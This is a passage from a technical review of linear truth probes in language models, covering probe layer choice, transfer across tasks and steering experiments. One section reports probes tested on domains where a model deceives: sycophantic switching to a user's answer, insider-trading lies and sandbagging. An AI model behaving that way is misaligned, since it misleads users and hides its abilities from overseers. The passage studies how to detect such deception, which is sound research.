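For F0 to F3, Poulis and colleagues found a sharp transition in the middle layers. Probes from early layers pointed in different directions from one another, while those from late layers were much more alike. The counting and arithmetic probes converged less.

Some caution is needed with these comparisons. When the training data are easy to separate, many directions do it perfectly, so two logistic regressions can have a low cosine and still read the same feature. A mass-mean direction would be easier to interpret. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and averaging preserves sums, so

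$$\theta_\ell = \theta_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell,$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the average difference between what layer $\ell$ writes for true statements and what it writes for false ones. If mass-mean directions stop changing after the middle layers, the later layers must be writing little that differs between true and false, or writing it along the direction that is already there. Poulis and colleagues did not measure this, but anyone with the activations could.

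### Asking the model to judge the statement

In the experiments above, the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues also placed the statement between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:", and trained new probes at the final colon. On F0 to F2, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. On counting and arithmetic, the new and old directions were more similar in the last layers. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had very similar directions.

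The old probes often did worse on the new activations. The drops were sharp but limited to certain layers for F0 and F1, and large across all layers for F3 to F5. The arithmetic probes dropped less. AUROC ignores a shift that affects every statement equally, so the question must have changed how true and false statements differ from each other or from the noise.

Including a question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, A1 probes averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2 without a question and 1.0 with one. A2 probes transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, however, the benefit appeared mostly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

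Control experiments varied the prompt to narrow down the cause. Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Removing "Answer" brought the direction back close to the original, even though the question was still there. Two other prompts, which kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a nonsense phrase or an instruction to read the sentence, also changed the direction, but less. With these two prompts, transfer was about the same as without a prompt.

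The improvement seems to require both a question about correctness and a position where the model would answer it. One explanation is that the probe detects the answer the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment found that activations at the answering position encode this answer directly, since applying the model's output layer to them gave variants of "true" as the top words. The answer would be represented in much the same way for statements about sums and about cities, which would explain the better transfer. But the probe would then detect what the model is going to answer, which can differ from what its activations represent over the statement itself.

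### Where transfer to harder tasks fails

At layer 25, without a question, probes trained on F0 worked well on F1 to F3 but much worse on F4 and F5. Training on a harder task didn't solve this. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 itself scored 0.82, so the activations contain information about whether an F4 statement is correct that the F3 direction mostly misses. Arithmetic followed the same pattern, with a probe trained on A2 scoring below 0.65 on A3.

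Truth also becomes a much smaller part of the activations. The probe's direction accounts for 17.0% of the variance on F0 and 29.3% on F2, but only 3.3% on F3 and 1.1% on F4. A small share doesn't necessarily prevent classification, since the probe on A1 works well with only 1.0%. It probably hurts plain mass-mean probes more, because they don't correct for the noise around the signal.

Poulis and colleagues repeated the experiments on the other three models and found the same limit on harder factual tasks. But the models have only 2 to 9 billion parameters and come from two families. The probes read only the last token, so they could miss information stored elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. Statement length may still have influenced the results, despite the test with different lists. The researchers also didn't check the models' own answers, so the results don't show whether a model without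 a clear truth direction still counts correctly.

### Choosing a layer

No layer was best for every task, but most detectors use only one. Researchers have used activation patching, a variance ratio, validation accuracy, or a fixed depth to choose that layer. Cross-layer attention probes such as LayerMix combine layers instead.

Patching is the only one of these methods that tests whether later layers use the activations. Marks and Tegmark chose the latest layer at which copying in the activation at the full stop still had a strong effect, which was layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They note that their plots looked similar across a broad range of middle layers. Patching requires a separate run for every layer and position, and a model that can answer the question.

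The variance ratio is much cheaper. It compares the distance between the true and false averages with the spread around them:

$$R = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu|^2 + |\mu^- - \mu|^2}{V^+ + V^-},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the variances within the true and false examples. If the classes are equal in size, the numerator is half the squared length of the mass-mean direction. Bürger and colleagues used this ratio to choose layer 12 in LLaMA-3-8B, 14 in the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B and 16 in Gemma-7B. Bao and colleagues got 13 for LLaMA-2-13B, two layers before the one Marks and Tegmark found by patching. In Llama-2-7B, they saw a peak only for Spanish translations.

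One weakness of the ratio for this purpose is that researchers compute it separately for affirmative and negated statements. The squared lengths of the two mass-mean directions are $4|G+P|^2$ and $4|G-P|^2$, which average to $4(|G|^2 + |P|^2)$, so a long $P$ raises the ratio as much as a long $G$ does. The ratio can therefore favour a layer where a probe trained on affirmative statements scores at or below chance on negated ones. This may be why Bürger and colleagues chose a layer where $P$ is still large. Pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements before computing the averages would remove $P$ from the numerator.

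Second, the denominator includes noise that doesn't affect the probe. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the ratio is 0.4 and the plain mass-mean probe has an AUROC of 0.90. Adding a third coordinate with a variance of 10 and no relation to truth lowers the ratio to 0.08, but the AUROC stays the same.

Validation accuracy measures the probe's performance directly. Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layer by cross-validated AUROC. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tried every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B, refined the search among the best five, and chose layer 33. Bao and colleagues had also chosen layer 33 for Llama-3.1-70B, using the variance ratio. In every model family tested, the base and chat versions had the same best layer, although the base versions declined more sharply after it.

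Choosing a good layer may matter more for differences of means than for logistic regression. *RAPTOR* (2026) compared the two on general concepts such as sarcasm and hate speech, across six models and six datasets. Its tuned logistic probe averaged 81.9% accuracy over all layers and 86.6% at the layer with the best validation accuracy. The gaps it reports between the two methods imply 74.7% and 82.7% for a difference of means. Choosing the layer by validation accuracy therefore added about 8 points for the difference of means and 5 for the logistic probe.

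Choosing a layer by validation accuracy still fails if the validation data share the training data's confound. On affirmative city statements, layers 4 to 10 look almost as good as layer 16, but a validation set with negated statements would rule out the earlier layers.

A fixed depth is the weakest basis for choosing a layer, though it is sometimes good enough. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes at half, three quarters and full depth in nine models to detect errors the models shared. On data like their training data, mass-mean probes had AUROCs of 0.847, 0.838 and 0.823 at those depths. Only one of twelve comparisons with the final layer showed a difference whose 95% interval excluded zero, which could easily happen by chance. All three depths are past the layers where Poulis and colleagues found reversals, so these results don't show how well probes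 work in early layers.

Practical constraints can also determine which layer is used. *Decodability is Not Causality* used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B instead of the reported peak at 21, because of constraints on its tools for breaking activations into features. This makes little difference when neighboring layers perform about equally well. Walker and colleagues compared centroids with activations at the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which is less suitable for a single test. In the instruction-tuned version, polarity and truth are about equally strong near that layer, so the comparison could come out differently a few layers later.

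### Peak layers in quantized models

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested every layer of three instruction-tuned models stored at a reduced precision of 4 bits per weight, which lets them run on a consumer graphics card. The probes read the last token of paired example answers from the benchmarks, not answers the models generated. Each dataset had 400 items. The table gives the AUROC of the best linear probe, with its layer in brackets.

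| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32) | Qwen2.5-7B (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 (13) | 0.904 (16) | 0.915 (19) |
| HaluEval, answers with a source | 0.998 (15) | 0.998 (18) | 0.997 (19) |
| FEVER, claims about Wikipedia facts | 0.955 (17) | 0.960 (14) | 0.921 (20) |
| Simple generated facts | 1.000 (32) | 0.998 (18) | 1.000 (17) |

Small neural networks never beat the linear probes by more than 0.01. A separation ratio, the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes, levelled off at about the depth where the probes peaked. That suggests that differences of means would do best at similar depths, though Aiersilan did not train mass-mean probes. Using one fixed layer per model, about 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen, would cost at most 0.02 in AUROC on these datasets. (Here layer 0 is the embedding, before any processing,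 so the numbers can be one higher than in other papers.)

The depths of the best layers are more informative than their scores. Aiersilan chose each best layer using the same test results that the table reports, and a test set had only about 80 items, so the scores are somewhat too high. A bigger problem is that the 200 true items in the generated dataset come from just 78 facts, so the same statements probably appear in both training and test data. On HaluEval, the spread of attention in the first layer already gave AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941. A signal that early probably reflects how the answer relates to the supplied passage more than what the model knows.

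Aiersilan also compared the probes with methods that sample several answers from the model and measure how much the answers disagree. These methods scored between 0.425 and 0.541, but the comparison was unfair to them, as Aiersilan acknowledges, because they measure uncertainty about the question, while the labels describe an answer the model didn't write. Aiersilan didn't include a full-precision baseline, so the results show that probes work in compressed models but not whether compression makes the probes worse.

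Aiersilan also didn't train on one dataset and test on another. A stable peak around the middle layers of Llama and Mistral shows where the supplied answers are easiest to separate, but it doesn't show that the directions at those layers are similar or still work on negated statements.

### What happens when a model reads a wrong answer

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) followed correct and incorrect answers through every layer of four models. For a query about which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, for example, the model received either "911" or the British "999". Of the 300 queries about transport, medicine and finance, 182 required a specific rule, 66 were easier, and 52 were neutral, meaning that no fact favored either answer.

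In LLaMA-2-13B, the cosine similarity between the activations for the two answers fell from 0.99 at the embedding to 0.49 about a third of the way through the model, then rose to 0.94 at the end. The accuracy of logistic regression peaked at 85% at about the same depth and ended at 76%. Accuracy peaked at 82% in Mistral-7B, 47% of the way through the model, and at 79% in StableLM-2 1.6B, 21% of the way through. It declined after the peak in all three models, but the decline was not statistically significant in any of them.

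Marín also measured how far each answer moved the activation from its value for the query alone. Correct and incorrect answers moved it almost the same distance, within 3%, but in different directions. Single-layer probes can detect the result of this rotation, because movements of equal length in different directions end at different points, though Marín argues that they cannot detect the rotation itself. A mass-mean probe depends on the difference between those points being similar from one query to the next, which neither the lengths nor the angles measure. The transfer tests come closer to measuring this similarity. At half depth, logistic regressions trained on one subject had an average AUROC on the others of 0.87 in LLaMA-2-13B, 0.84 in Mistral and 0.80 in StableLM-2.

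Activations for the neutral queries also diverged, to a cosine of 0.59, which means much of the effect comes from reading two different answers rather than from one being wrong.

The paper's most striking claim is that models actively suppress the correct answer. At each layer, Marín applied the model's output layer to the activation and compared the resulting scores for the correct and incorrect answers, $z^+$ and $z^-$:

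$$\kappa = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}.$$

A $\kappa$ of 0.5 means no preference. When the model had read the wrong answer, $\kappa$ fell to 0.08 in both LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral, at 0.85 and 0.91 of the depth. When it had read the correct answer, $\kappa$ ended at 0.77 and 0.76. The answer already in the text scored higher each time. A general tendency to favour words the model has just read would produce this pattern even if the model did not suppress the truth, and Marín mentions a similar explanation.

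The fourth model, Qwen2 1.5B, showed none of these effects. Marín takes this as a sign that they appear only above a certain model size, but that is doubtful for two reasons. The probe had only one valid layer in that model, which may indicate a technical problem, and Vicidomini's probes separated true from false affirmative statements well in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is just as small.

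## Whether one truth direction serves other tasks and contexts

Choosing a good layer doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on a new kind of text. Most of the successful transfer tests so far were between short factual statements, and Poulis and colleagues' probes performed poorly even on such statements when they required longer counting. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions ranging from some that work in almost every domain to others that work in only one. Transfer would then depend on which of these directions the probe learns from its training data.

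### Ten domains in one model

Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ten domains. Five of these are kinds of truth:

| Domain | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O. | Water has the formula CO₂. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
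| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a harmful act | "This is not wrong", about the same act |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four domains, and the ethical examples came from an existing benchmark. The false statements vary in form, so the word "not" alone doesn't identify them. Each statement appears as if it were the probed model's own reply, but the probe's target is whether the statement is true, as in Marks and Tegmark's work.

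In the sycophancy domain, the target is honesty rather than truth, correctness or support by a source. The model first answers a multiple-choice science question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and favours some answer. If the model switches from its first answer to the user's, the reply counts as a lie, whichever answer is correct.

In the expectation-inverted domain, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies because they go against what the user asked for. The last three domains are existing tests in which the model has a reason to deceive: insider trading, hiding its abilities (sandbagging) and role-play.

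The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation over the reply. Ying and colleagues also tried differences of means and linear discriminant analysis, but chose logistic regression based on how well it transferred between the kinds of truth. The results therefore don't directly describe mass-mean probes.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophancy and the expectation-inverted statements. The sycophancy probe reached 0.60 on definitions, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

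The score of 0.28 is more informative than one near 0.5 would be, because the labels in this domain are reversed. A probe that learned only literal truth from them would score close to 0 on ordinary facts, so the expectation-inverted probe seems to have learned partly literal truth and partly something else. Any probe that works on both kinds of data needs a component that changes sign with the instruction, much as the polarity-dependent direction changes sign with "not".

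Further training may have made sycophancy harder to detect. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on the first four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. But in the Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so the difference depends partly on how researchers fit the probe.

### Studies that found wide transfer

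In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained probes for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA alone and found that they generalized poorly to eight other datasets. The mass-mean probe's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 50.7%, and that of logistic regression from 82.3% to 54.4%. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63.3%.

These probes classified an answer as true if its score was at least zero. If all the scores on a new dataset shift in the same direction, accuracy can fall to 50% even when the probe still ranks true answers above false ones. The collapse in accuracy may therefore come partly from the cut-off. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so reporting it would have shown whether the ranking also got worse.

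The second experiment used 49 datasets from 17 types of task. Liu and colleagues kept three types for testing (sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries) and trained on the rest. They joined the outputs of the most accurate attention heads for each training dataset, so the probe read several layers at once. The probe was about 70% accurate on the unseen types of task. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance, which suggests that the variety of training data matters much more than the quantity.

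The probes read prewritten answers, so they are mostly tested on whether a given text is true, though for summaries the test is whether the source supports the text. A GPT-4 model wrote many of the false answers, while the true ones came from the datasets. The same differences in style could therefore recur across tasks, and a probe could improve its score by detecting style rather than truth. Even without this problem, 70% accuracy would be fairly weak support for a "universal" hyperplane, though it is much better than the accuracy of probes trained on one dataset.

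Bao and colleagues trained on less varied data and tested more kinds of target. For these tests, they trained their four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated statements together, using Llama-3.1-8B. All the probes also worked on the truth of statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder for three of the six topics. They also worked on the correctness of prewritten exam answers and answers the model generated itself, and on whether a supplied text supported answers and summaries. On exam questions, the statement-trained probes generally did better than probes trained on exam questions.

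Example questions in the prompt usually helped, and giving some of them wrong answers made almost no difference on the exam questions. The probes apparently classified the last answer and used the rest as context.

In one test of practical use, the model wrote 20 answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, and 55.3% were correct. A support vector machine trained on the statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones. The probe transferred from simple statements to the model's own answers, but it still accepted most of the wrong ones.

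### Studies that found separate directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied only whether a model's own answers are correct. They had the model answer questions from seven datasets, had another model grade the answers, and trained a logistic regression on each dataset. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Results were similar at three quarters of the depth and in two other models.

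Probes trained on one of three factual question sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on the other two. Probes for biology questions and for mathematics mostly didn't transfer. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh did clearly worse than probes trained on the seventh. A more flexible probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better.

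Azizian and colleagues' results conflict less with Bao and colleagues' than the titles suggest. Both groups found transfer among factual questions. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, while Azizian and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the target task, so a score of 0.70 could meet the first standard and fail the second.

A probe that predicts a model's own errors may fail to transfer between tasks because the errors have different causes. A model may get an arithmetic question wrong because of a slip in the calculation, and a trivia question wrong because it never learned the fact. A probe can do well on trivia by detecting signs of missing knowledge, such as an unfamiliar name, but these would be useless for arithmetic. Its failure to transfer doesn't show that the model lacks a common representation of whether a finished statement is true.

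Choosing a probe's cut-off more carefully only partly controls its errors on unseen tasks. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off using held-out examples with known labels, reduced the average to 25%. A stricter version designed for several tasks reduced it to 9%, but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

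They also give geometric evidence. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. When they restricted each probe to a few of the 3,584 coordinates, most pairs shared fewer than 15% of their selected coordinates. This small overlap is weak evidence that the probes use separate information, because when several coordinates carry the same signal, a sparse probe can rely on just one of them, and two probes can easily end up with different ones.

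*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared correctness directions from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.17, and no pair had a cosine above 0.31. Mean-difference directions from separate hallucination datasets can also be nearly at right angles.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable at all when the wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered text, so the probes didn't have to transfer from the original wording. A low score therefore means that the probe couldn't find the information even with suitable training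 data.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on simple statements started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the text became less probable to the model. AUROC also fell this way on three question-answering benchmarks, and the decline was no smaller for questions that the model normally answered correctly. Larger models were no more robust, as Llama-3.1-70B showed the steepest decline of the models tested and Gemma-3-4B showed almost none.

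Some of this decline probably occurs because the changes damaged the statements. A typo in a city's name can make a claim impossible to check, and a bad translation can change a statement's truth value while its label stays the same. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes are unnatural. Still, the result limits what any fixed direction can do, since a fixed direction cannot recover information that a new probe can't find.

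Negation was the exception and hardly affected a newly trained nonlinear probe, so Haller and colleagues attribute the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported to the trained probes rather than to the model's representations.

### Why low cosine similarity does not rule out transfer

Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first separates true from false statements and has a variance of 1, while the other two are unrelated noise with a variance of 0.01 each. Probe A has the weights (1, 3, 0) and probe B has (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. But their scores have a correlation of $1/1.09$, or about 0.92, because the coordinates on which their weights differ barely vary. If true and false statements average 0.9 and −0.9 on the first coordinate, each probe has an AUROC of about 0.99.

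Logistic regression can easily produce such weights. The weight on a coordinate that hardly varies has little effect on the training error, so chance features of the dataset can determine it. Thousands of these weights together can dominate the cosine.

Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

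This measure, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of domains, it explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The probes for definitions and empirical facts had an ordinary cosine near zero, even though the transfer AUROC between the two domains was 0.99.

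The 98% is partly expected, because probe B, trained on the test domain, almost perfectly separates that domain's true and false examples. If probe A's scores are highly correlated with probe B's, A must separate them well too. Computing the measure requires probe B, and therefore labels from the test domain, so it can help explain transfer but can't predict it for a domain without labels.

A high ordinary cosine can also be misleading. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but they rank examples in opposite orders when the first coordinate is constant across the data.

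Mass-mean directions don't have arbitrary weights of this kind, so the cosine between them is more informative. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the mass-mean directions of two datasets, probe A separates the true and false averages in dataset B by $\theta_A \cdot \theta_B$, and a cosine of exactly zero leaves no separation. But a small positive cosine may be enough to classify dataset B well. If its averages lie 20 apart and the cosine is 0.1, they lie 2 apart along probe A's direction. With a standard deviation of 0.5 along that direction, the AUROC is above 0.99.

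Two nearly orthogonal directions can still be related. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The largest cosine that *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* reports for Llama-3.1-8B has a magnitude of 0.10, about six times that. This is only a rough baseline, because real activations are far from evenly spread.

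### Separating general from specific directions

A probe trained on all ten domains worked about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even where transfer between two domains fails. This is correct if a truth direction is any direction that separates true from false statements in every domain, but the existence of such a direction doesn't show that the model represents something common to all the domains.

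Suppose that truth lies along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another. A probe trained on either domain is useless on the other, but their sum, (1, 1), works on both. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They took this as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, but the sum would work just as well if the seven probes were identical. Leaving a domain out of training is a better test of a common feature. Liu and colleagues' 70% and Azizian and colleagues' large drops on that test are consistent with at most a partly shared feature.

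To find both general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues adapted a method that repeatedly removes information from the activations. They call their version Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection), and it has two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains, save its direction, and delete the part of every activation along it. Then train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Do the same for smaller groups of related domains.
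2. With these shared directions removed, train probes on each domain separately, again deleting each direction before looking for the next.

The first general direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After the removals, the directions from the second stage still classified their own domain well, but most were close to chance on the others. (The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions it removed. The numbers in the main text add up to 14 and those in the appendix to 22.)

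The failure on other domains results partly from the method, because the first stage deletes what the domains share. The more important finding is that so much information remains within each domain. Some of that information may not concern truth. Gemini wrote the false statements, so a direction that captured how Gemini falsifies facts about fictional characters would look just like a direction for truth about fiction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the generated data may contain such features.

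In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that erases all linear information about a label. They erased the truth information for one domain and trained new probes on the others. These probes still worked on their own domains, so none depended entirely on the erased information. But they now transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which domain had been erased. This is good evidence for truth directions shared by some domains but not all. A model they fitted to the scores gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

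### Steering with the two kinds of direction

The steering experiment moved to Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. For each question, Ying and colleagues paired the correct answer $a^+$ with an incorrect answer of the same type $a^-$, such as another person's name. They then added a multiple of a direction to the output of the feed-forward block at layer 15 and measured the change in

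$$\log P(a^+) - \log P(a^-).$$

Most of the domain-specific directions helped, with an average change of +0.05, while the general direction hurt, averaging −0.07. With natural logarithms, these are a 5% rise and a 7% fall in the ratio of the two probabilities. The effects were largest where the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability (about +0.10 and −0.11), and minimal where it gave the wrong answer a higher one. So the helpful directions mostly made the model more confident about answers it already had right.

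The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring but not for steering. Their experiment is limited evidence for this. All the questions concern facts, which favours directions from factual datasets, while the general direction also has to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The experiment also used the weights of logistic regressions as directions, and these often steered worse than mass-mean directions in earlier experiments. The test would be more informative if it used general and specific mass-mean directions and included questions on which the model tends to give in to the user.

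### How a preceding premise changes the verdict

The same statement can also get a different score depending on the text before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* with pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, from two datasets. In SNLI, which is based on picture descriptions, the premise might be that four children are playing in some water and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The model never sees the picture, so the target is whether the premise supports the hypothesis. EntailmentBank contains school science questions, and its hypotheses are answers that the model could also judge from memory.

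The prompt describes each premise as "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers also replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, neither of which should change the verdict on the hypothesis. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with their premises. The table shows the most accurate mass-mean probes for LLaMA-2-7B. The middle columns give the average probability of hypotheses that the premise supports. The last two columns give the size of the irrelevant text's effect as a multiple of the real premise's.

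| Dataset | Premises in training | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | Random characters | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| SNLI | No | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

A real premise moved the probability in the right direction even when the training data contained no premises. But on SNLI, the output of the probe trained without premises changed in the same way whether the prompt called the premise correct or incorrect. The probe may have been detecting the association between water and being wet, which remains when the premise is called "incorrect", just as Paris remains associated with France when a sentence contains "not".

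The effects of irrelevant text are harder to judge because the measure ignores the direction of the change, so random fluctuations add to it. Dividing by the premise's effect also inflates the measure when that effect is small. This probably explains part of the values of 0.99 and 1.10 on SNLI. Training with premises reduced the effects of irrelevant text, but they were still at least half as large as those of a real premise.

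Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions to infer a hypothesis from a premise. In LLaMA-2-13B, they shifted the activations over an affirmed premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. The measured probability that the hypothesis was true fell by up to about ten percentage points when the premise supported it, and rose when the premise contradicted it. Mass-mean directions had a larger effect than logistic regression directions for shifts of the same length. The direction therefore carries some information from one sentence to the next, which is stronger evidence for a common role than classification alone.

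### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two classes has no good way to handle a claim the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and "neither" if neither has enough support. Their earlier example about the invented city of Staakess belongs to the "neither" class.

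Unknown statements need not score halfway between true and false, so a mean-difference probe can't reliably catch them by abstaining in the middle. Suppose that true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and unknown ones (0.8, 3). The second coordinate would identify an unknown statement, but the probe uses only the first, where the statement scores about the same as a typical true one. Conformal prediction can make the probe abstain on unusual scores, but 0.8 isn't unusual.

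Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), learns from examples of all three classes and from every token. It treats a statement as a "bag" of activations and assumes that only a few of them carry the relevant signal. Training a detector for true statements works as follows:

1. Fit a support vector machine that pushes every token of the other statements to the negative side. For each true statement, require only that the average score be high enough for one positive token among negative ones. With eight tokens, the target is $(1 - 7)/8 = -0.75$.
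2. Score the tokens of the true statements. Relabel a token as positive if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens.

Two more detectors learn in the same way, one for "false" and one for "neither". A softmax regression turns the three scores into probabilities, and conformal prediction then gives the set of labels that remain plausible.

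sAwMIL beat an ordinary three-class support vector machine in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset when both had to judge whole statements. On the last token alone, however, the ordinary version did about as well. Much of the advantage over mean-difference probes therefore seems to come from training on the third class. The "neither" examples all contain invented names, so the detector may recognise strange words rather than missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests with more natural examples.

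They also found that the "true" and "false" directions aren't opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood on a single axis. This doesn't follow, because each detector also has to exclude the third class. In the example above, true and false statements lie on one line. But if the classes are equal in size and each direction is the average of one class minus the average of the other two, the "true" and "false" directions have a cosine of about 0.04 instead of −1.

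Their steering test, which compares the correct ending $c$ with a random ending $r$ of the same length, is more convincing. Adding any vector to an activation can change the probabilities of many words, so a rise for the correct ending alone may have nothing to do with truth. They shifted the activation both ways along the direction and recorded each ending's change in log probability, $\Delta$. The effect specific to truth is a difference in differences:

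$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^+ - \Delta_c^-) - (\Delta_r^+ - \Delta_r^-).$$

For example, suppose the positive shift changes the correct ending by +0.5 and the random one by +0.3, and the negative shift changes them by −0.4 and −0.3. The correct ending moves by 0.9 in total and the random one by 0.6, so only 0.3 of the change is specific to the correct ending.

The normalised effect, on which the mean-difference direction came last, is the size of $\beta_3$ divided by the unexplained variation. It ignores the sign of $\beta_3$, so a direction that consistently made correct endings less likely would also score well. Ying and colleagues' measure keeps the sign, so it could show that their general direction did harm.

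## Attention across layers to detect wrong answers

The best layer for a truth probe and the direction the probe finds there both change with the task. Cross-layer attention probes use all the layers, so researchers don't have to choose one. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) introduced this design, which they called CLAP, in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. They expected the useful layers to differ between tasks, so they used attention to let the probe learn which layers to use. The probe predicts whether the model's own answers are correct, and all the experiments use live generation.

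### From one vector per layer to one score

CLAP reads the activations at the end-of-answer token, which marks where the model stops writing. An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2024), supports this choice. It compared several token positions and got the best results at the last generated token.

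With LLaMA-7B's 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe receives 131,072 numbers per answer. It turns them into one score as follows:

1. Multiply each layer's activation $x_\ell$ by a learned matrix $W_p$ with 128 rows and 4,096 columns. The result, $s_\ell = W_p x_\ell$, has 128 numbers. All layers share this matrix, which makes sense because they all add to the same residual stream.
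2. Put a learned vector $s_0$, the summary token, in front of the 32 projected vectors. It starts out the same for every answer.
3. Pass the 33 vectors through one or two encoder layers. Each has an attention block and a feed-forward block, like a layer of the language model, but every position can draw on every other.
4. Take the output $r$ at the summary token and compute the probability that the answer is wrong, $p = \sigma(w \cdot r + b)$.

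In the standard form of attention, the summary token gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{i=0}^{32}\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad q = W_Q s_0, \quad k_j = W_K s_j,$$

where $m$ is the length of $q$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The attention block then updates the summary token to

$$r' = s_0 + W_O \sum_{j=0}^{32} a_j W_V s_j,$$

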